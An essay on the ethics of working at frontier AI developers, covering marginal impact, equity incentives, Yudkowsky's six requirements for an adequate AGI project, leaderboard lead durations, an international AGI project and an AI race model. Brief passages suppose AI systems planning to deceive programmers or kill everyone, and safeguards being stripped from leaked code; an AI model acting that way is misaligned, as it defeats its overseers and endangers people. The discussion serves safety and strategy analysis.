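# When does working for a frontier AI developer serve the common good?

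## The decision and how its effects are judged

Frontier AI developers are organisations that train AI models at or near the highest capability yet reached. In late 2026 the leading ones are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, with Meta, xAI and several Chinese companies some way behind. Some of the people these companies most want to hire believe that the technology could lead to catastrophe, even human extinction. For them a job offer is also a moral problem, because accepting it would mean helping, in some sense, to build a technology they fear.

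People who fear that AI could destroy humanity disagree about whether to work for the companies developing it. Carlsmith (2025), a philosopher who had written about AI risk for years, explained in *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* why he was joining Anthropic to help design the character of its model Claude. He also put the probability that AI destroys humanity's entire future in double digits. Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model. Mint's *Researcher Jacob Coxon who warned 'AI could kill us all'* quotes his public accusation that both companies were "gambling with our lives". Neither man thinks the danger is small, so their disagreement must be at least partly about something else.

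Arguments about these jobs tend to run three questions together:

1. Is the developer's overall effect on the world good?
2. Is the effect of this particular person's working there good?
3. Is it permissible to take part, even if the effect is good?

### The company's effect and the person's

Judging a developer's overall effect means comparing the world with the company to the world without it. Carlsmith makes this comparison for Anthropic and feels worse about the world without it, though he is less sure than he would like to be. He adds that the comparison can mislead unless it accounts for what all of Anthropic's staff would be doing if the company didn't exist.

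A person's marginal effect is the difference her participation makes, compared with what would have happened without it. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice to people who want to do good, contrasts a job's tangible, direct impact with its true, counterfactual impact in its 2015 article *‘Replaceability’ isn’t as important as you might think (or we’ve suggested)*. The counterfactual figure subtracts whatever would have happened anyway, including the work another candidate would have done in the same post.

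An employee can do good at a company that does harm, or harm at a company that does good. Take a security engineer who guards model weights, the files of numbers that make up a trained model, at a company she considers reckless. She may wish the company did not exist and still be right that, since it does, everyone is safer if nobody steals its models. 80,000 Hours, in *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), guesses that securing powerful systems is beneficial however responsible the company is, and that working in its communications department is not. A researcher may also admire a developer and still do harm on balance by joining it, if she leaves a government testing institute that cannot find anyone as good to replace her.

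Carlsmith thinks that, to a first approximation, a new employee strengthens whatever the institution is already doing, so someone who joins a harmful institution should expect to do harm unless her own work pushes in a different direction. He thinks the work of several people he knows does so, at places he considers more likely to be harmful than Anthropic.

How large is one person's effect? 80,000 Hours' *Anonymous advice* collects answers from eleven unnamed experts, and one of them tries to put a number on it. About 6,000 authors attended NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021, so one more researcher is an increase of 1/6,000. The expert expects the benefits of having a risk-conscious person inside the field to be much larger than that. But the fraction means little until one multiplies it by the stakes. Suppose, purely for illustration, that all the research that makes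 AI more powerful adds ten percentage points to the chance that eight billion people die. An equal share of that is

0.10 × 8,000,000,000 ÷ 6,000 ≈ 133,000

expected deaths per researcher. The same multiplication also inflates the benefits of good safety research, so the sum could still come out either way. It does make it hard to say that one person's contribution is too small to worry about.

An equal share is probably the wrong assumption anyway. Another expert in the same collection argues that AI talent is extremely concentrated and that top researchers individually account for much of the field's progress. On that view, a very able person who chooses safety research over making models more powerful both speeds up safety research and slows the growth of AI capabilities.

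Carlsmith mentions a further complication without trying to resolve it. If many people reason the same way, their choices are correlated. On some theories of rational decision, each of them should therefore evaluate the policy "people like me take these jobs" rather than the effect of a single hire. One more safety researcher at a developer may do some good, but a policy that sends most safety researchers to the same developer leaves governments and universities with too few.

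### Taking part when the effect is good

Almost everyone agrees that a surgeon may not kill one person to save five others with the organs, even though more people would live. In *Is it ever OK to take a harmful job*, 80,000 Hours applies this reasoning to careers and argues that a job can do more good than harm and still be impermissible. It roughly reads the philosophical literature as showing that many people accept a serious harm once the benefits are about 100 times larger. More consequentialist people might accept 10 times, and more rule-minded people might require over 1,000. If the harm is an unintended side effect, benefits two to five times larger may be enough. It also matters whether the people who end up worse off have consented and whether the arrangement exploits anyone.

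These tests give mixed results for AI developers. Nobody there builds models in order to cause a catastrophe, so the harm is a side effect, which favours the lower ratios. But the people who would die in a catastrophe have not consented to the risk, which counts against the lower ratios. Using any ratio also requires knowing the size of the harm and of the benefit, as 80,000 Hours notes. Here both are small changes in the probability of an event that has never happened, so a researcher who claims that her work prevents a hundred times more harm than it causes is guessing at both numbers.

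How much the ratio of benefit to harm matters depends on how one weighs doing harm against failing to help. A 2013 post from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health-law centre at Harvard, describes a bombing that saves 101 civilians but foreseeably, though unintentionally, kills 100 others. The bombing seems wrong on non-consequentialist grounds, and the post compares it to a career that does great harm and only slightly more good.

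A worker can also share in a wrong without changing the outcome. *What is complicity?* summarises a 2013 account by the philosophers Lepora and Goodin, in which complicity requires an act that potentially contributes causally to someone else's wrongdoing. On this account, a researcher who develops a better facial-recognition algorithm contributes to the harm that others later do with it. Katz, writing about consumers in the *Journal of Ethics and Social Philosophy*, argues that a purchase can contribute causally to a harm even when so many others contribute that the purchase makes no difference. If that is right, a worker whose marginal effect is zero could still be complicit.

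In *Replaceability, career choice, and making a difference*, MacAskill (2014) considers objections to morally controversial careers based on harm and on integrity. Bernard Williams described the classic integrity case in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist who opposes chemical and biological weapons, is offered a job at a weapons laboratory. He learns that if he declines, the laboratory will hire someone who would take the research in more dangerous directions. If only consequences count, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning leaves out the special responsibility each of us has for what we do ourselves, as opposed to what others will do if we don't act.

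Some people believe it is never acceptable to do work that speeds up AI while nobody has a plan for making it safe, a position 80,000 Hours reports without endorsing. Someone who holds this view does not need to estimate her marginal effect.

### Capabilities work and safety work

Much of the argument depends on what kind of work the person would do. Capabilities work is work whose main effect is to make AI systems more powerful, or to bring more powerful ones sooner. Safety work is work whose main aim is to reduce the harm that AI systems could do. It includes security, evaluation, policy and alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue what its designers intend, even when it is more capable than they are. Because capabilities work is defined by its effect and safety work by its aim, the same piece of work can be both.

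Reinforcement learning from human feedback is the standard example. After pretraining alone, a language model continues text plausibly but makes a poor assistant. Its developers have it produce several answers to a request, and people mark the ones they prefer. A second model learns from those marks to predict which answers people will like. The developers then adjust the first model until its answers score well with the second. 80,000 Hours observes that most people regard this as an alignment technique, and that it has helped control models. A model that does what people ask is also a much better product, and the technique has arguably sped up the whole field, which leaves less time to solve the harder problems.

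An expert in *Anonymous advice* thinks alignment work should directly reduce the risk, because it makes a model more useful without giving it a much better understanding of the world, and many people expect that understanding to be what makes a misaligned system dangerous. Remmelt (2024), in *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, instead expects safety researchers to do harm by working at DeepMind, OpenAI or Anthropic, in part because alignment techniques help the companies turn general-purpose systems into products. Both accept that alignment makes models more useful. Who is right depends on how much the extra usefulness hastens the next, larger model, compared with how much control the technique will still provide once models are dangerous. Nobody has measured either. Another of the anonymous experts adds that even a pure gain in safety can backfire if it hides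 evidence of a later problem or encourages a company to release a model it would otherwise have held back.

Developing advanced AI sooner is also not necessarily worse. If researchers hold back while computing power keeps growing, progress may later come in a sudden jump, leaving less time to study models that resemble the dangerous ones but are not yet dangerous. 80,000 Hours takes this possibility (a "hardware overhang") seriously, though it still regards acceleration as the main reason not to work at these companies.

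### What "the common good" can mean

So far "good" has mostly meant a lower chance of catastrophe, and people who expect a catastrophe tend to give that meaning far more weight than any other. "Good" can also mean benefits, such as medical advances and economic growth, that are shared widely rather than going to only a few people. Carlsmith takes these benefits seriously but does not think they currently justify the risk of developing superintelligence, AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. He thinks the only viable justification for trying is that someone else may build it anyway.

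Another criterion is the distribution of power. Carlsmith objects to any private company, including his new employer, having the power to expose all of humanity to such a danger. A careful developer that reached superintelligence first and avoided disaster would do well on catastrophic risk but could do very badly on this one, because it would hold enormous power over everyone else. Carlsmith supports a global, enforceable halt to the development of superintelligence, but he warns that a halt could also produce extreme concentrations of power.

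Consent is a separate question, because a decision can turn out well without the consent of the people it affects. The Statement on Superintelligence, a public petition, calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and "strong public buy-in". Several employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed. Carlsmith explained in the comments under *Leaving Open Philanthropy, going to Anthropic* that he had not signed, mostly because of the second condition. He wanted to work out what kind of public support an otherwise safe technology should need, beyond ordinary democratic decision-making. This is difficult because societies do not usually vote on new technologies, but that practice may be a poor guide here, since few technologies are developed by people who think their work might kill everyone.

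Someone who doubts the extinction risk would weigh the same job quite differently, and so would someone who thinks that faster AI saves lives. A crude sum shows where they part from Carlsmith. Let *L* be the number of deaths that advanced AI would prevent each year once it exists, *N* the number of people alive, and *d* the added probability that everyone dies because AI arrives a year sooner. Counting only the lives of people now alive, a year's acceleration is worth having if

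*L* > *d* × *N*, or equivalently *d* < *L* ÷ *N*.

If *L* were eight million and *N* eight billion, the threshold would be 0.1%. These inputs are made up, but they show how little added risk would cancel a large humanitarian benefit. Someone who thinks *d* is practically zero should see capabilities work as the most valuable work at the company, and much safety work as either quality control or delay. Someone who puts *d* at one percentage point should want to slow down. Counting future generations as well makes the loss on the right-hand side far larger, so the threshold falls towards zero. Carlsmith thinks that delaying superintelligence by at least a few years is probably better even for someone entirely selfish, because the delay would improve their odds of surviving to enjoy the benefits. The doubter can dispute all of this and still object to the job because of how much power the company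 will hold.

### Pay in shares

The person making these judgements usually stands to gain from one of the answers. Frontier developers pay a large part of their staff's compensation in equity, meaning shares in the company or rights to buy them. This equity vests, meaning the employee owns it only after working for a set period. Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reports Coxon's account that Anthropic employees must stay six months for their stock to vest and that he left after four. He told her that he therefore had nothing to gain by talking up Anthropic's value. He still holds equity in OpenAI, his previous employer.

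Unvested shares give employees a reason to stay. 80,000 Hours notes that some people stay longer than they think they should, hence the phrase "golden handcuffs". Once the shares vest, their owners lose money whenever the company gives up commercial success for safety, and they could lose a great deal if it dropped out of the race. Shares can also affect what people say after they leave. Until May 2024, OpenAI threatened departing employees with the loss of their equity to get them to sign agreements that barred them from criticising the company or acknowledging that the agreements existed.

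People disagree about how much this biases anyone's judgement. In the comments under Carlsmith's essay, an Anthropic employee who holds equity said that the equity accounted for a tiny fraction of their bias, far less than friends, status and a stable job. Another commenter replied that people are often unaware of what motivates them, so not noticing a motive is weak evidence that it is absent. The reply seems right, but it applies equally to friends and status, which an employee cannot simply decline.

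Equity can also do good. Another commenter, who helps colleagues plan their donations, says that relatively early Anthropic employees get a three-to-one match when they donate up to half of their equity, and later ones get a one-to-one match on up to a quarter. Someone who plans to donate her equity has reason to count the match as part of her marginal effect, and it gives her one more reason to think well of the job.

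Refusing the shares would remove the conflict for one person, at a high price. In the same discussion, Carlsmith raises a problem with refusal as a general policy. If only safety staff gave up their equity and developers did not make up the difference in cash, safety researchers would earn far less than the colleagues who make the models more powerful. Strong researchers who care about both safety and money would then have a reason to choose capabilities work.

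## Yudkowsky's six requirements for a project worth joining

A researcher who has accounted for how her shares might bias her still needs a standard for judging the developer. Eliezer Yudkowsky wrote one of the most demanding. He co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small nonprofit in Berkeley that studied alignment years before the large developers did, and he had often complained that there was "no good guy group in AGI". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is roughly an AI system that can do the full range of intellectual work that people do. He meant that a researcher who wanted to contribute to the common good had no project worth joining, or even one that came close.

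In November 2017 an AI researcher asked Yudkowsky what a good project would need, and he answered with a list of six requirements. MIRI's staff wanted to publish it for years but never produced a revision they were happy with. Rob Bensinger, who worked there, proposed releasing the original almost unedited, and it appeared in May 2022 as *Six Dimensions of Operational Adequacy in AGI Projects*. Yudkowsky calls a project "operationally adequate" if it meets the minimum on all six.

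### What each requirement asks for

The researcher had asked Yudkowsky to describe minimal, adequate and good levels of performance. He tends to divide projects sharply into adequate and inadequate, but he gave three grades for every requirement, plus a few higher ones that he thought very hard or impossible to reach.

| Requirement | Token | Improving | Adequate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trustworthy command | Nobody who rejects the very idea of alignment, or who wants an AGI in every household, holds legal or practical control. | A contract gives control of the code and ideas to the research group that understands alignment, and denies it to the board. | Everyone in command, including every board member, knows how hard and dangerous alignment is. The board accepts that technical leaders may stand ready to erase the disks if it decides to release the AI openly. |
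| Research closure | Staff accept that some colleagues want to keep ideas secret. A researcher can decline to publish at moderate personal cost. | A closed group inside the project, with management's blessing, holds back whatever might help others build AGI. | Everyone agrees with closure, and people learn only what their own work requires. |
| Operational security | Strangers can't wander through the building. | An employee's little brother can't steal the code. The project encrypts its files, and members of the closed group sign confidentiality agreements. | A major government couldn't steal the code unnoticed without an unusual effort. Staff pass government-style screening, and the AGI runs in a guarded room on machines with no outside connection. |
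| Common good commitment | Leaders make vague promises about democracy and fair shares, and don't openly wish to be dictators. | Leaders openly favour being kind to people, and would release a cancer cure if they had one and could do so safely. | Leaders commit to a long-run goal such as doing what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought longer. Until then, they put avoiding harm to humanity ahead of their other good ideas. |
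| Alignment mindset | Some leaders vaguely grasp that an AI won't automatically do what its owner wants, and have hired people who at least pretend to work on this. | The safety team's work is neither obvious nor wrong, and leaders expect alignment to take some extra effort. | A technical lead who has proved able to invent deep new alignment measures has practically unlimited authority. Everyone expects the work to be terribly hard. |
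| Resources | The project has enough money, talent and computing power to attract more. | It can reach an unusual goal a year or more ahead of the field, provided DeepMind doesn't try first. | It is two years ahead of everyone, and rivals might not catch up even if they tried. |

Trustworthy command matters because whoever controls a running AGI can undo every other precaution. Yudkowsky gave two examples of people he did not want in that position. He believed that Larry Page, Google's co-founder, expected AGI to be friendly of its own accord and was liable to see alignment as an attempt to keep it in chains. Elon Musk had apparently wanted, in December 2015, to publish the code of superhuman AI. Musk then sat on OpenAI's board, and if he could sway a majority of it, OpenAI failed even the token level. (He left the board in February 2018.)

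Closure keeps a project from giving away its ideas, which AI researchers in 2017 routinely did by publishing papers. Security keeps other people from stealing those ideas. Yudkowsky thought both were necessary because he expected caution to make a project's AI less capable. A design that its makers can understand will often perform worse than one they can't, so a less cautious rival with the same ideas would finish first.

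The alignment mindset requirement is adapted from computer security. A programmer with ordinary paranoia blocks the attacks he can think of, while one with a security mindset tries to design the system so that whole classes of failure can't occur, writes down the assumptions this depends on, and keeps checking that they are true. Yudkowsky wanted someone like that in technical control because he expected some of the deep ideas in any alignment plan to turn out wrong partway through, and somebody would have to notice before they caused a disaster and think of a replacement. An adequate project would also build the least powerful AGI that could prevent the next project from destroying the world.

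The list is slightly inconsistent about resources. Its opening summary requires a lead of at least one year over less cautious competitors, but the adequate level requires two. A later MIRI post, *Two clarifications about “Strategic Background”*, restates the criteria and lists heavy prioritisation of alignment work separately, for a total of seven.

### The year in which a leak could be fatal

The security and closure requirements rest on Yudkowsky's expectation that the first project to build an AGI would be unable to use it safely for at least a year. During that year, the system would be powerful enough that anyone with the code could remove the safeguards, increase its capability and immediately destroy the world. Its developers would not yet have aligned it well enough to carry out even the one limited task that would stop others from destroying the world.

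Yudkowsky thought catastrophe would follow automatically if the code reached the public in that period. If it reached several intelligence agencies or corporate spies, catastrophe was still very likely, since at least one would misjudge the danger and each would fear the others. He considered stolen ideas nearly as bad. He guessed that a rival who learned a careful project's main insights could use a tenth of the labour to build an AGI that nobody can align.

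Nate Soares, who then ran MIRI, had written a list that July of things that might delay a leading team, later published as *Brainstorm of things that could force an AI team to burn their lead*. He imagines a company called DeepAI whose system could be improving itself within a year if the company didn't care what happened next. DeepAI does care, and it keeps running into problems. It wants an alarm that goes off when the system thinks about something forbidden, but nobody can read the system's thoughts well enough to build one. When it stops the system from thinking about how to deceive people, the system can no longer ask its programmers a clarifying question. When it makes the system more capable, one component begins to dominate all the others. Many of the repairs require months of redesign and retraining, which is why a careful team needs a year's lead to make them.

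Soares warned that his list was narrow. He came to think that the real trouble would come earlier and be more embarrassing, with developers seeing signs that a system was planning to kill everyone and having no idea how to fix it. All of this is a programmer's informed guesswork about machines that did not exist, and it can't establish that the delay would be a year rather than a month or a decade. Someone who expects many developers to advance gradually and side by side, with no point at which a stolen file could destroy the world, should care much less about secrecy than Yudkowsky does.

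His scenario also explains why he asks about a project's long-term values as well as its caution. The first AGI would, by design, be too weak to defend anyone against a true superintelligence, so its operators would have to monitor every other project and forbid anything that might create one. This would give them a veto over other people's uses of AGI, such as enhancing human intelligence or copying human minds into computers. Yudkowsky feared a universe in which almost all thinking beings have no rights because somebody on Earth once decided that copied minds weren't people. He thought this could be much worse than extinction.

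Mitchell Porter, a commenter, objected that this amounts to taking over the world. The winning organisation would install an interim regime with a monopoly on AGI, and everyone would have to hope that the regime made no deadly mistake. Bensinger replied that the dangers were serious, but that he had heard no plausible alternative for dealing with the spread of AGI. People who judge developers partly by how they distribute power may find this reply alarming, because an operationally adequate project intends to hold more power than any company or government ever has and asks to be judged on its intentions.

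Weaknesses also spread when projects combine. If a project with adequate closure merges with one whose closure is only improving, Yudkowsky says, the merged project is improving, because its closed part is now a silo inside an open organisation. A project that screens its staff and then merges with one that doesn't has unscreened people in the building. For each requirement, then,

level of the merged project = min(level of *A*, level of *B*).

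The rule works well for security, since a thief needs only one way in, but poorly for resources, because two projects can pool their computers and researchers. Yudkowsky names merging with DeepMind as one way to get an adequate lead. So the quickest way for a careful project to get ahead could make it lose much of its secrecy.

### DeepMind and OpenAI in 2017

Yudkowsky rated DeepMind, Google's London laboratory, above OpenAI. DeepMind had many superior people and tools it hadn't shared. He believed that its head, Demis Hassabis, had been deliberately building an adequate lead until Musk set off an arms race and a fad for openness. He guessed that it might be possible to save the Earth if DeepMind restricted its important research to a silo, secured it properly, put it under trustworthy command and "somehow gained alignment mindset".

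He thought OpenAI was doing significantly better safety research, but as far as he knew, none of it applied to serious AGI. He thought neither company had made any progress on alignment mindset and both had a long way to go on common good commitment, which he said a mission statement about moral humility could not supply. If he had had a lot of money, he would have founded a new organisation around whichever OpenAI researchers could pass a screening. Former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic in 2021, but a year later Bensinger still thought no project was anywhere near adequate on all six requirements.

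Yudkowsky places these companies on or near the floor of a "logistic success curve". A logistic curve is S-shaped, so the probability of success, *p*, rises slowly at first, then steeply, then slowly again. Its slope at any point is proportional to *p*(1 − *p*), which is 0.25 at even odds and about 0.001 at odds of one in a thousand. If a first-rate security team could move either project the same distance along the curve, it would do roughly 250 times as much good at the one with even odds as at the other.

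If the curve is right, this is a serious reason to doubt the value of an ordinary job at an inadequate company, and writers close to MIRI have since argued against joining at all. But by the same multiplication as in the first section, one part in 250 of a large contribution to preventing extinction may still be more good than most people do in a career, so the list alone isn't enough reason for a security engineer to stay away.

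### Secrecy, and who can vouch for whom

A closed project is hard for outsiders to check. CronoDAS, another commenter, was "fairly allergic to secrecy" because it breeds groupthink and leaves fewer people who might point out that a plan is stupid. Yudkowsky's levels allow for dissent inside the project. At the adequate level, the board even lets staff overrule it by destroying the company's main asset. But the levels include no role for a regulator or a journalist.

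Bensinger answered that an adequate project should announce itself, so that good researchers and donors could join or fund it. He thought most of the requirements were basic, and that outsiders would usually benefit from knowing whether a project met them. Disclosure might work for guards and disconnected servers, which an inspector can verify without learning any research secrets. It seems much harder for alignment mindset, because a project would have to reveal its plan for controlling an AGI, and a good deal about how the AGI works, to show outsiders that the plan is sound.

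Secrets can also leak through staff. Ofer pointed out that researchers can quit, join a competitor or start one, and take what they have learned with them. A commenter called lc said security clearances may not help much, since they mainly filter out likely spies and rule-breakers and don't test whether someone can keep a secret. He suggested testing that directly by having a manager offer a man in one section a bonus for extracting a secret from another section, then wait to see whether anyone talks or reports the man.

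The alignment requirement raises a problem that Yudkowsky calls Graham's Design Paradox, after the essayist Paul Graham. The paradox is that people without taste in design can't tell which designers have it. He argues that, similarly, managers with no feel for alignment can't distinguish useful paranoia from executives' empty statements about risk, and don't realise what they are missing. He concluded that in practice somebody would have to trust him or Soares. The only other person he considered comparable was Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, and he thought Christiano's own scheme was far too expensive to work.

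The requirement that a project's technical lead meet with Yudkowsky's approval is nearly impossible for anyone else to apply. A job applicant can find out whether a company publishes its research, but she would have to ask Yudkowsky whether he approves of its technical lead. His own results also give limited support to the idea that he is the right judge. When the list appeared in 2022, Bensinger reported that Yudkowsky and Soares felt their past alignment research had failed, and that they knew of no new direction promising enough to focus on.

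The paradox still seems real. People who lack expertise often can't recognize it in others, and companies do hire the wrong experts. Computer security has a partial remedy, because a good attacker can prove her skill by breaking into something. That is why Yudkowsky's advice to recruit brilliant young security researchers makes sense, and it is probably the most usable part of the requirement. But it doesn't solve the problem, because nobody can yet prove their skill at aligning an AGI by aligning one.

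### Careful organisations

Even a company with the right leaders may not behave as they intend. Raemon, who helps run LessWrong, the forum that hosts Yudkowsky's list, agreed with him in 2022 that no AI company had adequate infrastructure for deploying AGI. He also wanted to know which improvements were achievable, since Yudkowsky often names one and then adds that attempting it would make matters worse.

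Many developers plan to use each generation of AI, while people can still control it, to help make the next one safe, and to stop if the next one looks too dangerous to run. In 2023 Raemon raised a more ordinary difficulty with this plan. Even if the technical part works, somebody still has to notice when it is time to stop, and the signs are subtle and inconvenient. A long pause leaves staff idle and worried about being laid off, so managers delay the decision. Capabilities researchers who don't believe in the danger can also leave and continue their work elsewhere, which is a version of Ofer's point about secrecy.

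Some organisations do manage this sort of care. Nuclear power stations and aircraft carriers, which management researchers call high-reliability organisations, run complicated, dangerous operations and very rarely have disasters. They treat a near miss as evidence that something is wrong, where another firm might be reassured that it avoided harm. In an emergency, they let the person who knows most about the problem decide, whatever their rank.

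Changing an existing organisation to work this way is slow. Raemon's example is Genesis Health System, which runs five hospitals in Iowa and reported a large fall in serious safety incidents after about eight years. He wasn't sure he believed the figures. But if they are right, a developer that began the same process in 2023 would finish around 2031, and Shane Legg, a co-founder of DeepMind, had estimated a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. The process is also easier for hospitals, because a patient's death is obvious to everyone there. Raemon concluded that a developer would be neglecting reliability if it ranked it seventh, and that it had to be among the top three priorities.

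Training and intelligence don't seem to be enough to keep people careful. One of Yudkowsky's readers described his wife's work in a high-containment laboratory that handled the COVID virus. Her colleagues were well educated and had passed a month-long safety course, yet they put off changing the filters and batteries in their protective suits and worked through the night without sleep. The anecdote is second-hand, but it fits a familiar pattern of people relaxing because nothing has gone wrong so far.

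Another reader thought the pressure had to come from outside, and predicted that any company with highly developed risk management would have a government regulator behind it. If that is generally true, Yudkowsky's list has a large gap, because he expects a project to hold itself to these standards and treats outside authority mainly as a threat. A third reader preferred to compare AI developers with companies that design computer chips or self-driving cars. These often have a separate team that only looks for faults, sometimes larger than the design team, and senior management reviews its evidence before a launch. An applicant can at least ask in an interview whether an AI developer has such a team and how management uses its findings.

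### How long leads last

A project must move faster than everyone else to get a year ahead, so the resource requirement conflicts with the purpose of the list. Closure limits the damage because rivals can't copy work they don't know about. But rivals react to the race itself as well as to published results, as Yudkowsky's complaint about Musk suggests. A project with a small lead also has reason to skimp on safety, since each month it spends on caution may let a rival overtake it.

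In 2026 leads among language models were short. Epoch AI, a research institute that measures AI progress, combines more than 50 tests into a single index of what these models can do. In July 2026 it reported in its newsletter, *The Epoch Brief*, which model had held the top place at each point since GPT-4's release in March 2023. GPT-4 led for 352 days, until Claude 3 Opus overtook it in February 2024. By June 2026 the top place had passed to a new model 17 times. The median stay at the top was about seven weeks, and the longest after GPT-4's was 98 days, for OpenAI's o1.

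Seven weeks is less than a seventh of the one-year minimum. The Decoder, a news site, sees the result as a sign partly of fiercer competition and partly of how unusual GPT-4 was when it appeared. GPT-4 is the only model in the data that came close to giving its maker the year Yudkowsky asked for, and it fell 13 days short.

The comparison slightly understates companies' leads, because Epoch AI counts models and Yudkowsky was concerned with projects. OpenAI's o1-mini led for 96 days before the company's own o1 overtook it, so OpenAI led for 194 days in a row, which is still too short. Some changes of leader also fall within the margin of error, and Epoch AI says that ignoring these would lengthen several leads moderately. Developers can also tune their models to do well on particular tests. Perhaps the largest uncertainty is that a company may keep its best system private, as Yudkowsky's ideal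 project would, and so be further ahead than its public releases suggest.

Since 2023 every model at the top of the index has come from the United States, and Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with gaps ranging from four to fourteen. If that gap held, a merger of all the American developers would have a lead of about seven months to use for safety work before a Chinese developer caught up. By Yudkowsky's own rule, the merged project would be only as secure as its most careless member.

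### An international project

Governments might create a lead by agreeing to stop the competition instead of outrunning it. Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), a note that the research group labels work in progress, tentatively favours this. It says the project should be politically feasible and have at least a short monopoly on building AGI, so that it can slow down at the dangerous moments. It argues that even being able to pause for a few months could be hugely valuable. It also says that no single country should control superintelligence, and that countries outside the project should benefit enough that they don't steal the model or race against it.

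The project would be modelled on Intelsat, the international body that began running communications satellites in the 1960s. Its founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, along with four countries that matter for making advanced chips (the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany). Members would agree to stop training frontier models outside the project. The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, to do the work, and would pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than would otherwise happen. A researcher who joined one of these companies could therefore end up working for the international project.

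Forethought expects the United States to join only if it keeps most of the control, so it gives the country 52% of the votes. It tries to limit what that majority can do. Half the data centres would be outside the United States, and each founding member could shut them all down. If the technology allows, each founder would hold part of the encrypted model, and two-thirds of them would have to agree before anyone could unlock it. Major decisions, such as what values to give the AI or when to release it, would need two-thirds of the votes and the consent of two-thirds of the founders.

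The second condition, the founders' consent, may matter more than the first. Companies can buy shares in the project but can't vote with them. If companies bought all of the 23% of shares set aside for later investors, and the project counted only voting shares, the United States would hold 52 ÷ 77, or about 67.5%, of the votes. That is just over two-thirds, so it could win the vote alone and would need only the founders' consent. The draft treaty at the end of the note requires only the two-thirds vote.

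Yudkowsky had considered something similar in 2017 and told people not to attempt it. The highest level on his resources scale, which he labels "Unrealistic", is a single global Manhattan Project with vastly more computing power than anyone else and ten or more extra years to get alignment right. He argues that nobody could create such a project with trustworthy command, an alignment mindset and a real commitment to the common good, so an attempt would just add another, more dangerous competitor. He also feared that if the resulting AGI did obey its owners, they would be the sort of people who might use it to cause suffering on an enormous scale.

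Forethought's project is more modest, a coalition of democracies under an American majority, but most of Yudkowsky's objection still applies. Governments would command it, and the proposal has no equivalent of his alignment mindset requirement. A technical lead with nearly unlimited authority would also fit badly into an organisation that settles the AI's values by a two-thirds vote. A government project might also lack competence. Yudkowsky thought the US National Security Agency could have assembled a serious AI effort if it had started in 2017. The commenter lc doubted this, arguing that the agency is good at tasks whose success is obvious to any manager, such as breaking into a particular router. In open-ended research, he said, someone who barely knew the tools could pass off his flailing as a breakthrough. Forethought concedes that bureaucracy could lead to incompetence, which could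 lead to an AI takeover, and that more participants could make secrets harder to keep.

To protect against bad leaders, Yudkowsky looks for people who deserve to hold the power, so he has to explain how anyone would recognise them. Forethought assumes that nobody deserves it and divides it up, which seems safer because it requires much less insight into character. But Forethought's proposal doesn't provide the knowledge needed to align an AGI, and a well-governed project without that knowledge could still kill everyone.

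Much also depends on what happens if the attempt fails halfway. A completed agreement would remove the project's competitors and create the lead that no company has managed to hold, but a half-completed one could leave the race as it is and add an entrant with government money and the largest training runs in the world. Yudkowsky warned about this outcome, and Forethought's plan would make it worse by starting the larger runs fairly soon.

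## A model of an AI race and the effect of a careful entrant

A new company, like a government, could make an AI race worse by joining it. Researchers who distrust the existing developers sometimes start one because they believe a careful competitor is better than none. Whether they are right depends on race dynamics, the pressure on competing developers to give up caution for speed because each fears another will finish first.

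*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this pressure in a few lines of algebra. It was first released as a technical report by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then published as a journal article in 2016. Later work on AI races still cites it, often to disagree with it.

### Two teams

Several teams compete to build the first advanced AI. Each has a capability *c* and chooses a level of safety *s*, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster, whatever precautions the losers took.

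A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the team's "enmity". At *e* = 0 the team doesn't mind who succeeds, and at *e* = 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster. Enmity between companies needn't involve dislike. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021), which reuses the model, suggests that a firm may prefer a rival's success to a disaster (*e* < 1) because coming first isn't worth much, or because a disaster would damage the wider economy.

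Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by choosing a level just below *s* − Δ. Undercutting is therefore worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, while letting the leader win is worth *s*(1 − *e*). The rival undercuts when

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), or equivalently *s* > Δ ÷ *e*.

So the highest safety level the leader can sustain is *s* = Δ ÷ *e*, or complete safety (*s* = 1) if Δ ÷ *e* is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues give the same formula. It describes a Nash equilibrium, in which no one can gain by changing only their own choice.

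With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 1, the leader can keep a safety level of at most 0.2 without being overtaken, and the probability of disaster is 80%. With the same lead and *e* = 0.5, it can keep 0.4, and the probability is 60%. Neither team wants this much risk, but they reach it by undercutting each other. Suppose both start at complete safety with *e* = 0.5. The rival can win by dropping to just under 0.8. The leader can then win again by reducing its own safety very slightly, the rival reduces its safety a little more, and so on until the leader reaches 0.4. At that point the rival would have to go below 0.2 to win, and it would rather lose than do that.

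### More teams, more enmity, more information

Capabilities vary, so the authors also work out the average risk when each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and a maximum, *µ*. A high *µ* means that skill and resources matter much more than skimping on precautions. They do this for three situations: nobody knows any team's capability, each team knows only its own, or everyone knows everything. For *µ* = 2, their formulas give these probabilities of disaster:

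| Teams and enmity | Nobody knows | Each knows its own | Everyone knows all |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| 2 teams, *e* = 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
| 5 teams, *e* = 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

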